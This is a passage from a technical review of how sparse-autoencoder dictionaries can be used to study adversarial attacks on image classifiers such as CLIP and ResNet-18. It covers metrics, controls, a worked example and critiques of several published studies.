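Gorton and Lewis used this ratio on ResNet-18 and expected it to exceed 1 if attacks exploit interference. But it would also exceed 1 if describing an unfamiliar vector simply took more latents. They compared attacked images only with clean ones, so their ratios can't rule out that noise would have a similar effect. A ratio of exactly 1 doesn't prove that the attack had no effect, because it may have replaced every active latent with another.

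Overlap is the number of latents active on both images, $|A \cap A'|$. The Jaccard similarity divides it by the number active on at least one of them:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap A'|}{|A \cup A'|}$$

The Jaccard index $J$ is 1 if the sets of latents active on the clean and attacked images are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose 500 latents are active on a clean image. If the attack replaces 100 of them with 100 others, $J$ is 400/600, or 0.67. If it keeps all 500 and adds 250 more, $J$ is 500/750, which is also 0.67. The number of shared latents distinguishes the two cases, since it is 400 in the first and 500 in the second.

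Counts show only whether each latent is on or off. The change in activation, $\Delta z_j = z'_j - z_j$, measures how much each latent moved, and sorting the latents by it gives a list to inspect by hand. A latent can change a lot without affecting the answer, because its direction may have little to do with either class. Stevinson and colleagues also compared the mean activation of the active latents. This mean can fall even when the total activation rises, if the attack weakly activates many additional latents.

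The cosine similarity between the two latent vectors is a single number, so it can hide differences between them. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used SAEs on the second-to-last layer of a ViT-B/16 classifier to compare matching patches of clean and damaged images. Despite the title, they used blurred and noisy images, not gradient attacks. Further training on blurred images raised the model's accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, but the distribution of cosine similarities hardly changed. Gao and colleagues infer that the improvement may not depend on fundamentally different representations. Alternatively, the relevant differences may have been too small to affect a similarity that depends mostly on the strongest latents.

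To test whether an attack creates false evidence for the target class, one can measure how much of the added activation belongs to target-class latents. If $T$ is the set of these latents, the share is

$$S_T = \frac{\sum_{j \in T} \max(\Delta z_j, 0)}{\sum_j \max(\Delta z_j, 0)}$$

A share of 5% may be large or small, depending on how many latents $T$ contains and how easily they activate. The baseline comes from repeating the calculation for the noisy copy and for a class that is neither the right answer nor the target. But $S_T$ leaves out latents whose activation falls, and it gives a latent with no influence on the answer as much weight as one that determines it.

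To account for influence, one can weight each change by its effect on the margin, the target's score minus the source's (the source being the true class):

$$c_j = \Delta z_j \; w_j \cdot (u_t - u_s)$$

Here $w_j$ is again the latent's direction, and $u_t$ and $u_s$ are the directions used to read out the target and the source. The weights are reasonable only near the end of the network, because later layers can amplify or cancel a change made earlier.

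### A worked example

In a small example, a layer has two dimensions and its dictionary has three latents. The source latent's direction is $(1, 0)$, the target latent's is $(0, 1)$ and an incidental latent's is $(0.6, 0.8)$. To compute a latent's activation, the encoder projects the activation vector onto the latent's direction, subtracts 0.3 and sets negative results to zero. The clean image has the activation vector $(1, 0)$, and the attack moves it to $(0.8, 0.5)$.

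| | Source latent | Target latent | Incidental latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Attacked image | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Change | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.28 |
| Effect of one unit on the margin | −1 | +1 | +0.2 |
| Contribution to the margin | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.056 |

The incidental latent rises most, but it supplies only 12% of the margin change that the dictionary accounts for. Its direction overlaps almost equally with the source and the target, so most of its effect cancels. Someone who sorted the latents by change might wrongly conclude that the attack works mainly through this unrelated feature. The source and target latents supply 44% each. The source latent contributes by falling, which $S_T$ does not count.

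The three contributions add up to 0.456, but the true margin rises by 0.7, from −1 to −0.3. The attack has not yet flipped the answer; a step about 1.4 times as long in the same direction would produce a tie. The dictionary therefore misses about a third of the change, mainly because of the target latent's threshold. The projection onto the latent's direction rises by 0.5, but the latent starts to activate only after the first 0.3. If its activation had risen by the full 0.5, the total would be 0.756, slightly too much, because the incidental latent counts part of the same movement again. The missing 0.244 is in the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the decoder fails to rebuild, so a study that adds up only the latents' contributions would leave it out.

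The same attack raises L0 from 2 to 3, a ratio of 1.5, and the Jaccard similarity is 0.67. The total activation rises from 1.00 to 1.28, but the mean over active latents falls from 0.50 to 0.43. The cosine similarity of the latent vectors is 0.87, even though the attack has covered 70% of the distance to a tie.

### Thresholds and tokens

Suppose the researcher counts only latents above 0.25. The source and incidental latents pass this threshold on both images, but the target latent, at 0.20, passes on neither. L0 stays at 2 and the Jaccard similarity is 1, so these measures show no change from the attack. A TopK dictionary that keeps the two largest latents would also leave out the target latent, which carries the false evidence for the target class.

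Stevinson and colleagues repeated their comparisons at two activation thresholds. The higher one, 0.1, keeps only the most active latents, while the lower one, 0.001, includes nearly every latent with an activation above zero. If an attack works through many small shifts, it could have a clear effect at the lower threshold and little effect at the higher one. But a change visible only at the lower threshold is harder to interpret, because very weakly active latents often have no discernible meaning.

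Results also depend on which token is measured. CLIP's output depends on the final CLS token, so changes to the patch tokens matter only while attention can still carry them to the CLS token. Joseph and colleagues found that in deeper layers the CLS token uses more of its dictionary and the patch tokens use less, which they attribute to information moving to the CLS token. A rise in L0 at the CLS token therefore can't be compared directly with a rise at the patch tokens, and each needs its own clean-image baseline at the same layer.

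A ViT-B/32 has 49 patch tokens per image, so one must also choose how to handle them. Stevinson and colleagues averaged them, which gives one vector per image but dilutes local changes. A feature with a strength of 2.0 in a single patch averages only 0.04, which is above the lower threshold but below the higher one. Another option is to encode each patch separately and count the distinct latents active in at least one patch. This preserves local changes, but a latent active in one corner counts as much as one active across the whole image.

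### Which latents belong to a class

The share $S_T$ requires a list of target-class latents, and the simplest way to get one is to average each latent over clean images of the class. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, did this for a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an SAE on the final CLS token. For a class $k$ with the set of images $C_k$, the average is

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{|C_k|} \sum_{n \in C_k} z^{(n)}$$

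where $z^{(n)}$ is the latent vector of image $n$. The latents with the largest absolute averages represent the class. This SAE has a linear encoder without a ReLU, so its latents can be negative, and a latent whose sign varies from image to image averages out to nearly zero.

The averages for the ViT had a clear structure, with strong latents specific to single classes. Flovik then tested the label of the main "church" latent by scaling down the classifier's final weights in proportion to that latent's direction. Accuracy on churches fell to almost zero, while the other nine classes were largely unaffected. This supports the label better than the average because it shows that the classifier depends on that direction. Flovik did not run adversarial attacks, so *SALVE* offers a way to label latents but no evidence of how attacks change them.

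Ten dissimilar classes are an easy case for labelling latents. When Flovik repeated the labelling on a ResNet-18 with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, classes shared more latents. One responded strongly to babies but also to boys and girls. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include several apes and monkeys besides the gibbon, so a CLIP dictionary may well have latents for "ape" or "long dark fur" and none for gibbons alone. If an attack towards "gibbon" raised the ape latent, the result would depend on whether the researcher had included that latent in $T$.

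A latent can also have a high average on a class without being specific to it. One that activates equally on every photograph of an animal could top the list for hundreds of classes. Such latents have high label entropy, so researchers can use that measure to screen them out. Researchers can also subtract a latent's highest average on any other class from its average on this class, and keep only latents with a large difference.

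A list of latents applies only to the dictionary it came from. Flovik trained ten SAEs that differed only in random initialization and data order. Each learned a different set of latents, but suppressing a class's dominant latent had almost the same effect in all ten. This is a reason for attack studies to repeat the measurement with several dictionaries and report shares for whole groups of latents.

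Flovik's linear encoder almost never outputs an exact zero, so L0 and Jaccard similarity have no meaning until the researcher sets a threshold on the absolute values. But a latent's value changes with any shift along its encoder direction, whereas the target latent in the worked example first had to reach a threshold.

*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead names the features before training, using a list of concepts such as "beard" or "bear head". A vision-language model labels whether each concept is present in a training image, a segmentation model marks where it is, and part of the autoencoder learns to predict both from the activations. A second, unlabelled part learns whatever remains. On face images in the early layers of a ResNet-18, the labelled part's reconstruction error was about 1.4 to 1.5 times as large for the background as for the face. The ratio was about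 1.0 for a comparison method trained only on whether concepts were present.

Such supervision reduces guesswork about names, but the labelled part covers only concepts chosen beforehand. Any other changes would go to the unlabelled part, which has only 36 units in these experiments. The method is therefore better suited to testing whether an attack raises a particular concept than to finding what else the attack changes.

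### Can a dictionary trained on clean images describe an attacked one?

An SAE learns to reconstruct the activations that ordinary photographs produce. An attacked image may produce activations unlike these, and the SAE could then drop the part that causes the model's error, so the latents would describe the photograph without the attack.

Stevinson and colleagues tested for this by splicing the SAE into CLIP. At one layer, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and let the remaining layers continue from there. If the model still gives the wrong answer, the reconstruction must have preserved enough of the attack to cause it. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet images with the SAE at different layers, numbered from 0 to 11:

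| Input | No SAE | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Noisy | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |
| Attacked | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |

At layers 2, 5 and 8, the SAE preserves the attack almost completely. It restores the right answer for only 1 to 2% of attacked images and lowers accuracy on clean ones by one percentage point. At layer 11, the last, it restores the right answer for 11% of attacked images but lowers accuracy by 14 points on clean images and 13 on noisy ones.

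Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the SAE may filter out some of the adversarial change. This fits a finding by Joseph and colleagues that, at some layers, replacing CLIP's activations with SAE reconstructions lowered the model's loss on ordinary images. With TopK dictionaries for the CLS token, the effect grew in later layers. Joseph and colleagues suspect that the SAE removes noise.

The choice of test images could also explain these results more simply. The test set contains only images that CLIP classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, so accuracy starts at 100% on the clean images and 0% on the attacked ones. Any disturbance of the activations, even a random one, can only lower the first figure and raise the second. Attacked vectors often lie close to the boundary with the true class, so a reconstruction error in an arbitrary direction could push some of them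 back across it. Adding random errors of the same size as the SAE's errors would show how much of the 11% is due to filtering. Either way, latents at layer 11 reflect what CLIP computes less faithfully than those at layer 8, although class-specific latents should be easiest to find at layer 11.

The good results in earlier layers also have limits. Later layers can repair small reconstruction errors, so high accuracy on clean images doesn't imply an exact reconstruction. If a test replaces only the CLS token at an early layer, the attack can still reach the output through the patch tokens. Stevinson and colleagues don't state which tokens they replaced. Most importantly, a faithful reconstruction doesn't show that the latents' names still describe an attacked image accurately.

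One remedy is to include altered images in the SAE's training data. Gao and colleagues did this in their study of blur and noise so that the dictionary would cover both clean and altered images. With adversarial attacks, however, the SAE could learn latents for the attack itself. It would then reconstruct attacked images better, but it could no longer show which features of ordinary photographs the attack imitates. Comparing a dictionary trained on clean images with one trained on a mixture would show how much the conclusions depend on this choice.

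### Testing the names with edited photographs

A latent's name may be inaccurate even when the image has not been attacked. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* by changing one thing in a photograph at a time. They trained SAEs on the final class token of CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2, using bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes and everyday scenes with 80 labelled object categories.

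Researchers first matched latents to the human labels, treating each latent as either on or off. They let up to three latents jointly represent one attribute, because an SAE may split "striped belly" into a latent for stripes and another for bellies. These small groups matched the labels better than single latents did, but every type of SAE still did much worse than a supervised linear classifier that used the same activations directly. Much of the information about an attribute can therefore be present in the model even when no latent isolates it. An attack on CLIP could thus change how the model represents the target concept without changing any target-class latent.

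Next, an image-editing model produced pairs that differ in one respect. It changed a bird's breast from plain to spotted, for instance, or removed an umbrella from a street scene. After checks by a classifier and by people, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs remained. Klotz and colleagues then calculated

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

For each pair, the response of a matched group is +1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 otherwise. $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average response for the attribute that the edit adds, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the average for the attribute it removes. If $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.6 and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.5, the score is 1.1. In the scenes, where the edits only remove objects, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is set to zero.

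The score was close to zero for untrained SAEs and random activations, as it should be. A popular measure of whether a latent has a single meaning, based on how similar the images that activate it are, barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Similar-looking top images are therefore weak evidence that a latent's name is correct.

Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's bird images, the match improved up to 2,048 latents, while the TAPAScore peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. The decline was milder with DINOv2, and some other types of SAE avoided it. It is too early to assume that the Prisma dictionaries, which are twelve times the size of the largest one tested (4,096 latents), do even worse, because Klotz and colleagues trained on much smaller and narrower sets of images. On the bird photographs,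 two types of SAE also reconstructed unseen images less well as the dictionary grew, which is a sign of overfitting.

The name matched to a latent can be wrong. A latent matched to "sports ball" had four tennis scenes as its top images, one of them without a visible ball. Latents matched to orange upper parts also responded to birds that were orange underneath. If an attack raised the activation of the "sports ball" latent, a researcher might report that the model had falsely detected a ball when it had detected something closer to a tennis court.

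Klotz and colleagues also counted how often a group of latents switched on or off when the edit was not meant to change the group's attribute. This happened in 12% of cases for the scenes and 21% for the birds. They consider these rates low, and some of the switches may come from edits that changed more than intended. Still, one in five is a substantial background rate when reading an attack. Such edited pairs could be a further control alongside the noisy copy, because they show how often latents switch when a visible but unrelated part of the picture changes.

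## How many features an attack switches on

If an attack exploits interference, it should nudge many features at once, so a dictionary should show more active latents on attacked images than on clean ones. Gorton and Lewis tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They counted active latents at five depths, with 100,000 images per condition, and found these averages:

| Depth | Clean L0 | FGSM L0 | PGD L0 | FGSM ratio | PGD ratio |
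|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.29 | 1.28 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.03 | 1.39 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 1.02 | 2.79 |

FGSM has its largest effect near the pixels and almost none at the last stage. PGD's effect grows with depth, eventually nearly tripling the number of active latents. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack with many steps is better at exploiting interference that has built up over the earlier layers.

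The gap of 225 active features between PGD and clean images at the last stage is too large to be chance. The published standard errors imply that the number of active features typically varies by about 22 among clean images and about 36 among PGD images, so the two groups should barely overlap. The gap between FGSM and clean images is 2, about a tenth of the variation among clean images.

On 15 September 2025, Gorton and Lewis corrected a plotting bug that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images in the figure first published with these numbers. They still describe the FGSM ratio as staying near 1.3 through the third stage, which doesn't match the 1.10 and 1.03 in their table.

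Some of the set-up is unclear too. Gorton and Lewis trained both ReLU and TopK dictionaries, the latter with $k$ of 8, 16 and 32, and they don't state which kind produced the counts. The clean averages all exceed 32, so the counts probably came from the ReLU dictionaries. Gorton and Lewis also describe the last stage as 2,048 channels wide, which matches the larger ResNet-50 rather than a standard ResNet-18, which has 512. Their dictionaries have eight latents per channel, so 351 active latents could be 2% or 9% of the dictionary, depending on the width.

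### How far the ResNet-18 counts support interference

At the last stage, PGD activates more latents than a simple version of the target-class account would predict. If an attack on a panda photograph added all the latents of a typical gibbon photograph and removed none of the panda's, the total could reach roughly 252, since each photograph activates about 126. PGD activates 351, so it seems to activate some latents that neither photograph would.

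The FGSM result is harder to reconcile with interference. FGSM can fool a ResNet-18 with one gradient step. In a separate experiment by Ding and colleagues, it reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy to 9.5%. If Gorton and Lewis's FGSM images were as effective, the network made mostly wrong predictions with almost the normal number of latents active at the last stage. If they were much less effective, the table partly compares failed attacks with successful ones. Gorton and Lewis report neither the success rates nor the attack budgets, so either could be true.

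Gorton and Lewis also studied versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained adversarially with $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 5. At each value of $k$, TopK dictionaries reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, which would leave a dictionary with fewer features to learn and fewer overlaps to separate. They say they have no other hypothesis for the improvement. Another possibility is that adversarial training makes activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap.

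Bereska and colleagues found the opposite trend in the late layers of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training increased the effective number of features. They propose that networks with spare capacity add features to become robust, while networks strained by a hard task drop them. This may reconcile the two results, since ImageNet is much harder than CIFAR-10.

A more direct test would be to count the active latents when the robust networks are attacked. In Gorton and Lewis's toy models, attacks activated few interfering features once the network had become robust. If the same mechanism causes the jump to 351 active latents, an attack of the same size should produce a smaller jump in a robust ResNet-18. Gorton and Lewis don't report this comparison.

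### Other causes of a higher count

An attack can increase the number of active latents (L0) even when their directions don't overlap. For example, a dictionary could have two orthogonal latents, $(1, 0)$ for pandas and $(0, 1)$ for gibbons. A clean image at $(1, 0)$ activates only the panda latent, and an attacked image at $(0.7, 0.7)$ activates both. Orthogonal latents can't interfere with each other, so L0 doubled only because the attack added evidence for the target class, gibbon.

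The number of active latents can also rise because the activation vector gets longer. Suppose four latents have a threshold of 0.3, and the clean vector's projections onto their directions are 0.50, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.16, so only the first latent is active. If the vector doubles in length, the projections become 1.00, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.32, and all four are active. The vector still points the same way, so a classifier that compares angles, as CLIP does at its output, would give the same answer.

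This could matter especially for PGD. Unless stopped early, untargeted PGD keeps raising the loss after the prediction has changed, and it may push the activations much further than needed to cause the error. Stopping the attack at the first wrong prediction, or rescaling each attacked vector to the length of the clean one, would show how much of the 2.8-fold increase remains.

A third cause is unfamiliarity, because an unusual vector may take more latents to describe. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues tested this in *From Noise to Narrative* (2025), using CLIP ViT-B/32 and no adversarial attack. For each layer, they trained a dictionary of 49,152 latents with an $\ell_1$ penalty. They then cut photographs into patches and shuffled them. L0 was higher on the shuffled photographs than on intact ones, and it rose more when the patches were smaller. The increase was largest in the middle layers.

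Unlike an adversarial image, which looks normal, a shuffled photograph looks obviously wrong to a person. But shuffling requires no knowledge of the model's weights and doesn't target overlaps between features. If a PGD attack on CLIP raised L0 in the middle layers, the increase alone would not distinguish the attacked image from a shuffled one.

Unfamiliar input can even activate directions that seem meaningful. Suresh and colleagues also trained dictionaries on CLIP's activations for 1.3 million images of random noise. For many of the resulting latents, the ImageNet photographs that activated them most had closely related labels. The tests with edited photographs showed that similar top images are weak evidence for a latent's name, but the researchers also ran a stricter check. They added a latent's direction to the activations of 32 unrelated photographs, and the latent passed only if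 all 32 predictions changed to its class. Some latents passed, particularly in the early and middle layers. An attack might therefore activate a recognisable but incidental latent just because the model is processing a strange input.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, found a similar effect in a language model. They trained a small GPT-2 model on children's stories without typos, and put a typo in every word of new stories. At layer 6, the number of distinct latents active over a story rose by nearly 30%. The typos were random, so again nobody had optimised the input against the model.

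The same study gives a good reason to use counts despite these problems. Two SAEs trained from different random starts learn different latents, but the latents together cover much the same space. A count therefore doesn't depend on whether any single latent has a correct name. The researchers also propose an "energy score", which combines the reconstruction error with the activation of unusual latents:

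$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - Dz\|_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $D$ the decoder, $s$ the median reconstruction error on the training data, and $p_i$ the share of training inputs that activate latent $i$. A latent active on half of those inputs adds nothing to the score, while one active on 1% adds about 4.6 for each unit of activation. The second term could reveal a shift from common to rare latents on attacked images even if L0 stayed the same.

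Unfamiliar input can also reduce activity. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that the last hidden layer of language models becomes sparser as inputs become less familiar. The proposed reason is that training builds dense representations for familiar patterns, while unfamiliar ones activate fewer dimensions. This sparsity was measured in the layer's own dimensions, not in SAE latents, so the result doesn't directly contradict the other two studies. It does mean that a baseline from one model or layer can't be used for another.

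### Attacks and random noise on CLIP

Unlike Gorton and Lewis, Stevinson and colleagues included noisy images for comparison in their preliminary study of CLIP ViT-B/32. At each layer, they plotted the number of active latents and the mean activation for clean, attacked and noisy images. They also plotted the overlap and Jaccard similarity between each altered version and the clean one. They made all these plots for the CLS token and for the averaged patch tokens, at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.001.

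Stevinson and colleagues published these results only as plots, with no averages in the text, so there is no CLIP figure to compare with the ratio of 2.8 for ResNet-18. They don't conclude whether attacks activate more latents than noise does, and they don't name any of the latents that changed. They present the work as a guide for later studies.

For the patch tokens, Stevinson and colleagues also counted the distinct latents active across a whole set of images. Unlike an average per image, this count can help distinguish attacks that add the same latents to every image from attacks that add different ones. Suppose an attack adds 20 latents to each of 1,000 images. The set as a whole could gain up to 20,000 distinct latents if they differ from image to image, but no more than 20 if the attack relies on the same small group of features every time.

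Random noise is a rather weak control for CLIP because the model hardly responds to it. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) compared CLIP's image vectors before and after a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail. The vectors of clean images and of images with Gaussian noise both stayed stable, and they differed little from each other even at a noise budget of 4/255. The vectors of attacked images changed abruptly once the filter removed the middle and high frequencies.

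Stevinson and colleagues used an attack budget of about 5/255, close to that noise level. If their noise was similarly strong, it probably moved CLIP's final image vector very little, so a difference between attacked and noisy feature counts near the output would not be surprising. Shuffled patches would be another useful control because they are known to raise L0 in this architecture.

Nobody appears to have repeated the ResNet-18 counts on CLIP or DINO by the end of 2026. Gao and colleagues did the closest recent work on a vision transformer, but they did not use gradient attacks or count latents.

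### Dictionaries that fix the count

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a TopK dictionary to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Such a dictionary caps L0, the number of active features, at $k$, so L0 might not rise under attack even if the attack had spread activity widely through the underlying model. Future studies will need to choose their dictionaries with this limit in mind.

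BatchTopK, a variant that Gao and colleagues used with $k = 32$, keeps the largest activations across a batch, so that inputs average $k$ active latents each. If a batch mixes clean and attacked images, the attacked ones can average more than $k$, which leaves fewer active latents for the clean ones. If all the images are attacked, the average is still 32. Some implementations switch to a fixed threshold after training, which lets the average change. To avoid these limits on the number of active latents, the 2026 study of typos used only dictionaries with an $\ell_1$ penalty.

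Stevinson and colleagues don't say whether their Prisma dictionaries used ReLU or TopK. With TopK, the number of latents above the 0.001 threshold could hardly rise, though the number above 0.1 could still change.

A measure of how evenly activation spreads across latents can distinguish cases that L0 can't. One option is the effective number of features from Bereska and colleagues, which a researcher could calculate for a single image. If two latents carry 90% and 10% of the activation, the effective number is 1.4. If they carry half each, it is 2. L0 is 2 in both cases.

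### The entropy of named concepts

Ding and colleagues measured something related with *Concept-SAE*, which assigns each concept on a prepared list a score between 0 and 1. They treat the score as the probability that the model represents the concept and calculate the entropy of the scores. They don't give the formula, but the usual one for a single score $s$ is

$$H(s) = -s\log s - (1 - s)\log(1 - s)$$

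averaged over the concepts. The entropy is low when most scores are close to 0 or 1 and high when many are near 0.5.

The researchers attacked images with FGSM and measured the entropy in two models. One was a ViT-B/32 that had learned from the image–caption pairs of LAION-2B and classified images without further training, as CLIP does. It had to label celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset as male or female, and to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. "Ordinary errors" in the table are unaltered images that the model classified wrongly:

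| ViT layer | CelebA, all clean | CelebA, ordinary errors | CelebA, FGSM | ImageNet, all clean | ImageNet, ordinary errors | ImageNet, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.249 | 0.273 | 0.320 | 0.225 | 0.217 | 0.171 |
| 2 | 0.234 | 0.257 | 0.353 | 0.210 | 0.213 | 0.170 |
| 4 | 0.223 | 0.246 | 0.379 | 0.198 | 0.207 | 0.213 |
| 6 | 0.216 | 0.235 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 0.206 | 0.187 |
| 8 | 0.197 | 0.212 | 0.291 | 0.163 | 0.184 | 0.174 |
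| 10 | 0.197 | 0.203 | 0.256 | 0.158 | 0.160 | 0.165 |
| 11 | 0.208 | 0.221 | 0.284 | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.192 |

On CelebA, the attack raised entropy at every layer, most at layer 4. On ImageNet, it lowered entropy at layers 0 and 2 and raised it slightly at the later layers. In the other model, a ResNet-18, entropy rose at all six layers tested, by 0.009 to 0.051 on CelebA and by 0.001 to 0.015 on ImageNet.

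Ding and colleagues first describe the increase as consistent across layers, but the results for the early ImageNet layers contradict this. They later suggest that in some layers the model becomes too confident in a few concepts, while in others it becomes uncertain about many.

Higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean the attack switched on more concepts. Entropy increases as much when a concept's score falls from 0.95 to 0.70 as when it rises from 0.05 to 0.30. It doesn't change if an attack makes an absent concept look present by moving its score from 0.05 to 0.95, so the measure could miss the clearest kind of false evidence for a target class.

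On ImageNet, ordinary errors raised the ViT's entropy more than FGSM did at layers 6 and 8, and the same was true of ResNet-18 on CelebA at the two earliest layers tested. Part of the effect may therefore come from images being hard to classify for any reason. Ding and colleagues didn't test random noise.

The size of the entropy change also doesn't track the attack's success. The ViT still classified 70% of the attacked CelebA portraits correctly, but only 12% of the attacked ImageNet images. Yet the entropy changed more on CelebA, where the attack caused fewer errors. This comparison is rough because the two tasks have different concepts and numbers of classes, and Ding and colleagues don't state the attack budget. Still, the entropy seems unlikely to be a direct measure of what makes the model fail.

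The entropy worked well for detecting attacks. Ding and colleagues flagged an image as adversarial if its entropy passed a threshold, using layer 4 of the ViT and layer 9 of ResNet-18. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Dataset and model | Concept entropy | Best of six earlier detectors |
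|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ViT | 0.974 | 0.901 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 0.940 | 0.896 |
| ImageNet, ViT | 0.948 | 0.876 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.869 | 0.828 |

The last row is puzzling because the published averages and detection scores are hard to reconcile. At layer 9 of ResNet-18, FGSM raised the average ImageNet entropy only from 0.185 to 0.186. Entropy would normally have to vary even less than that from image to image for such a small shift to give an AUC of 0.869. Ding and colleagues do report standard deviations below 0.001 for every layer. But if those figures described the variation between images, the ViT detector, with a shift of 0.015, should have been almost perfect instead of reaching 0.948.

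The detector was also tested only on FGSM attacks that were not designed to evade it. An attacker who knows the concept scores can add their entropy to the loss and search for a perturbation that changes the model's answer while keeping the entropy normal.

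## Whether the active features belong to the target class

A successful targeted attack on CLIP always moves the final image vector towards the target caption, so a dictionary at the last layer will show some movement towards the target whichever theory of adversarial examples is correct. The open questions are how early in the network this movement begins, which latents account for it, and whether ordinary photographs of the target class activate the same latents.

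### A close match to a caption proves little

An image can match a caption very well without containing anything a person would recognise. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started from a blank white image and changed one randomly chosen colour value at a time. They kept a change only if it raised the image's similarity to a chosen caption, and stopped after 50,000 attempts. For a ViT-B/16 from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, the final images differed from the blank one in only about 440 of their 150,528 colour values (0.29%). They look like white canvases with a few coloured dots.

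The adversarial images had an average cosine similarity of 0.33 to the intended caption, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the class and 0.18 for the blank image. The intended caption ranked first among 1,000 ImageNet captions in 94.1% of cases.

These images contain no object to mistake for another, so they aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, and Gupta and colleagues did not use a dictionary. The numbers still show how loosely a caption constrains the image vectors that match it in CLIP's output space. A cosine of 0.27 is an angle of about 75 degrees, so even a photograph that fits its caption lies far from it. Two image vectors that each have a cosine of about 0.3 with the same caption can be at right angles to each other. An attacked panda image could therefore match the gibbon caption better than a real gibbon photograph does, while sharing few latents with that photograph.

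Gupta and colleagues also blended the dotted images pixel by pixel with clean photographs of the target. As the photograph's share increased, similarity to the caption often fell sharply at first and recovered only when the blend was almost entirely photograph. They infer that the model matches the two kinds of image to the caption in different ways. But blending also fades the dots, and such a finely tuned pattern might stop working when faded, regardless of which features it activates.

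The result for DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without captions, has a different meaning because the target was the average vector of 50 clean photographs of a class. The dotted images reached an average similarity of 0.54 to it, compared with 0.58 for clean photographs, and the model ranked their target first in 85.8% of cases. Success therefore implies some resemblance to clean target images at the output, but not necessarily in earlier layers.

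### Splitting a perturbation into components

The most complete evidence on the layers before the output comes from convolutional networks and predates the open dictionaries for CLIP. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) studied five ImageNet classifiers: VGG-11, SqueezeNet, MobileNetV3, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. It used 50 photographs from each of eight classes (four kinds of road vehicle, horse, zebra, orange and banana) and attacked each photograph targeting each of the other seven classes in turn. With three attack methods and five networks, this produced 42,000 attacked images.

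Two of the methods were PGD and the closely related basic iterative method (BIM). The third, by Carlini and Wagner (C&W), searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's classification. The researchers also pasted adversarial patches onto 400 photographs. These patches are small, visible squares designed to make networks classify an image as a banana.

The cosine similarity between the activations of clean and attacked images fell faster than linearly with depth. In the last layers of ResNet-50 and MobileNetV3, it dropped to nearly 0.2 under the BIM and PGD attacks, so little of the original activation pattern remained. C&W usually caused smaller changes.

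Next, they analysed the change itself. If $f_L$ is the part of the network up to layer $L$, the perturbation inside the network is

$$\tilde\delta = f_L(x + \delta) - f_L(x)$$

At each position in the image, $\tilde\delta$ is a vector with one number per channel. The vectors from many images and positions form a matrix $A$, which a matrix factorisation approximates as $A \approx WM$. Each row of $M$ is a direction, called a component, and $W$ records how much of each component is present at each position. The components form a dictionary much smaller than an SAE's.

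Mikriukov and colleagues used two kinds of factorisation. One of them, principal component analysis (PCA), finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much variance each explains. The table gives the share of all PCA components needed to explain 50% and 90% of the variance in one deep layer of each network. The figures for BIM are almost the same as those for PGD.

| Network (channels) | PGD, 50% | PGD, 90% | C&W, 50% | C&W, 90% | Patch, 50% | Patch, 90% |
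|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 (512) | 8.6% | 53.3% | 6.5% | 47.4% | 0.4% | 19.6% |
| SqueezeNet (512) | 8.9% | 53.3% | 9.4% | 53.9% | 0.9% | 25.8% |
| MobileNetV3 (960) | 3.8% | 35.7% | 2.3% | 26.5% | 0.7% | 17.9% |
| ResNet-18 (512) | 11.5% | 58.3% | 10.4% | 52.8% | 1.1% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50 (2,048) | 2.7% | 23.7% | 1.3% | 12.1% | 0.3% | 7.6% |

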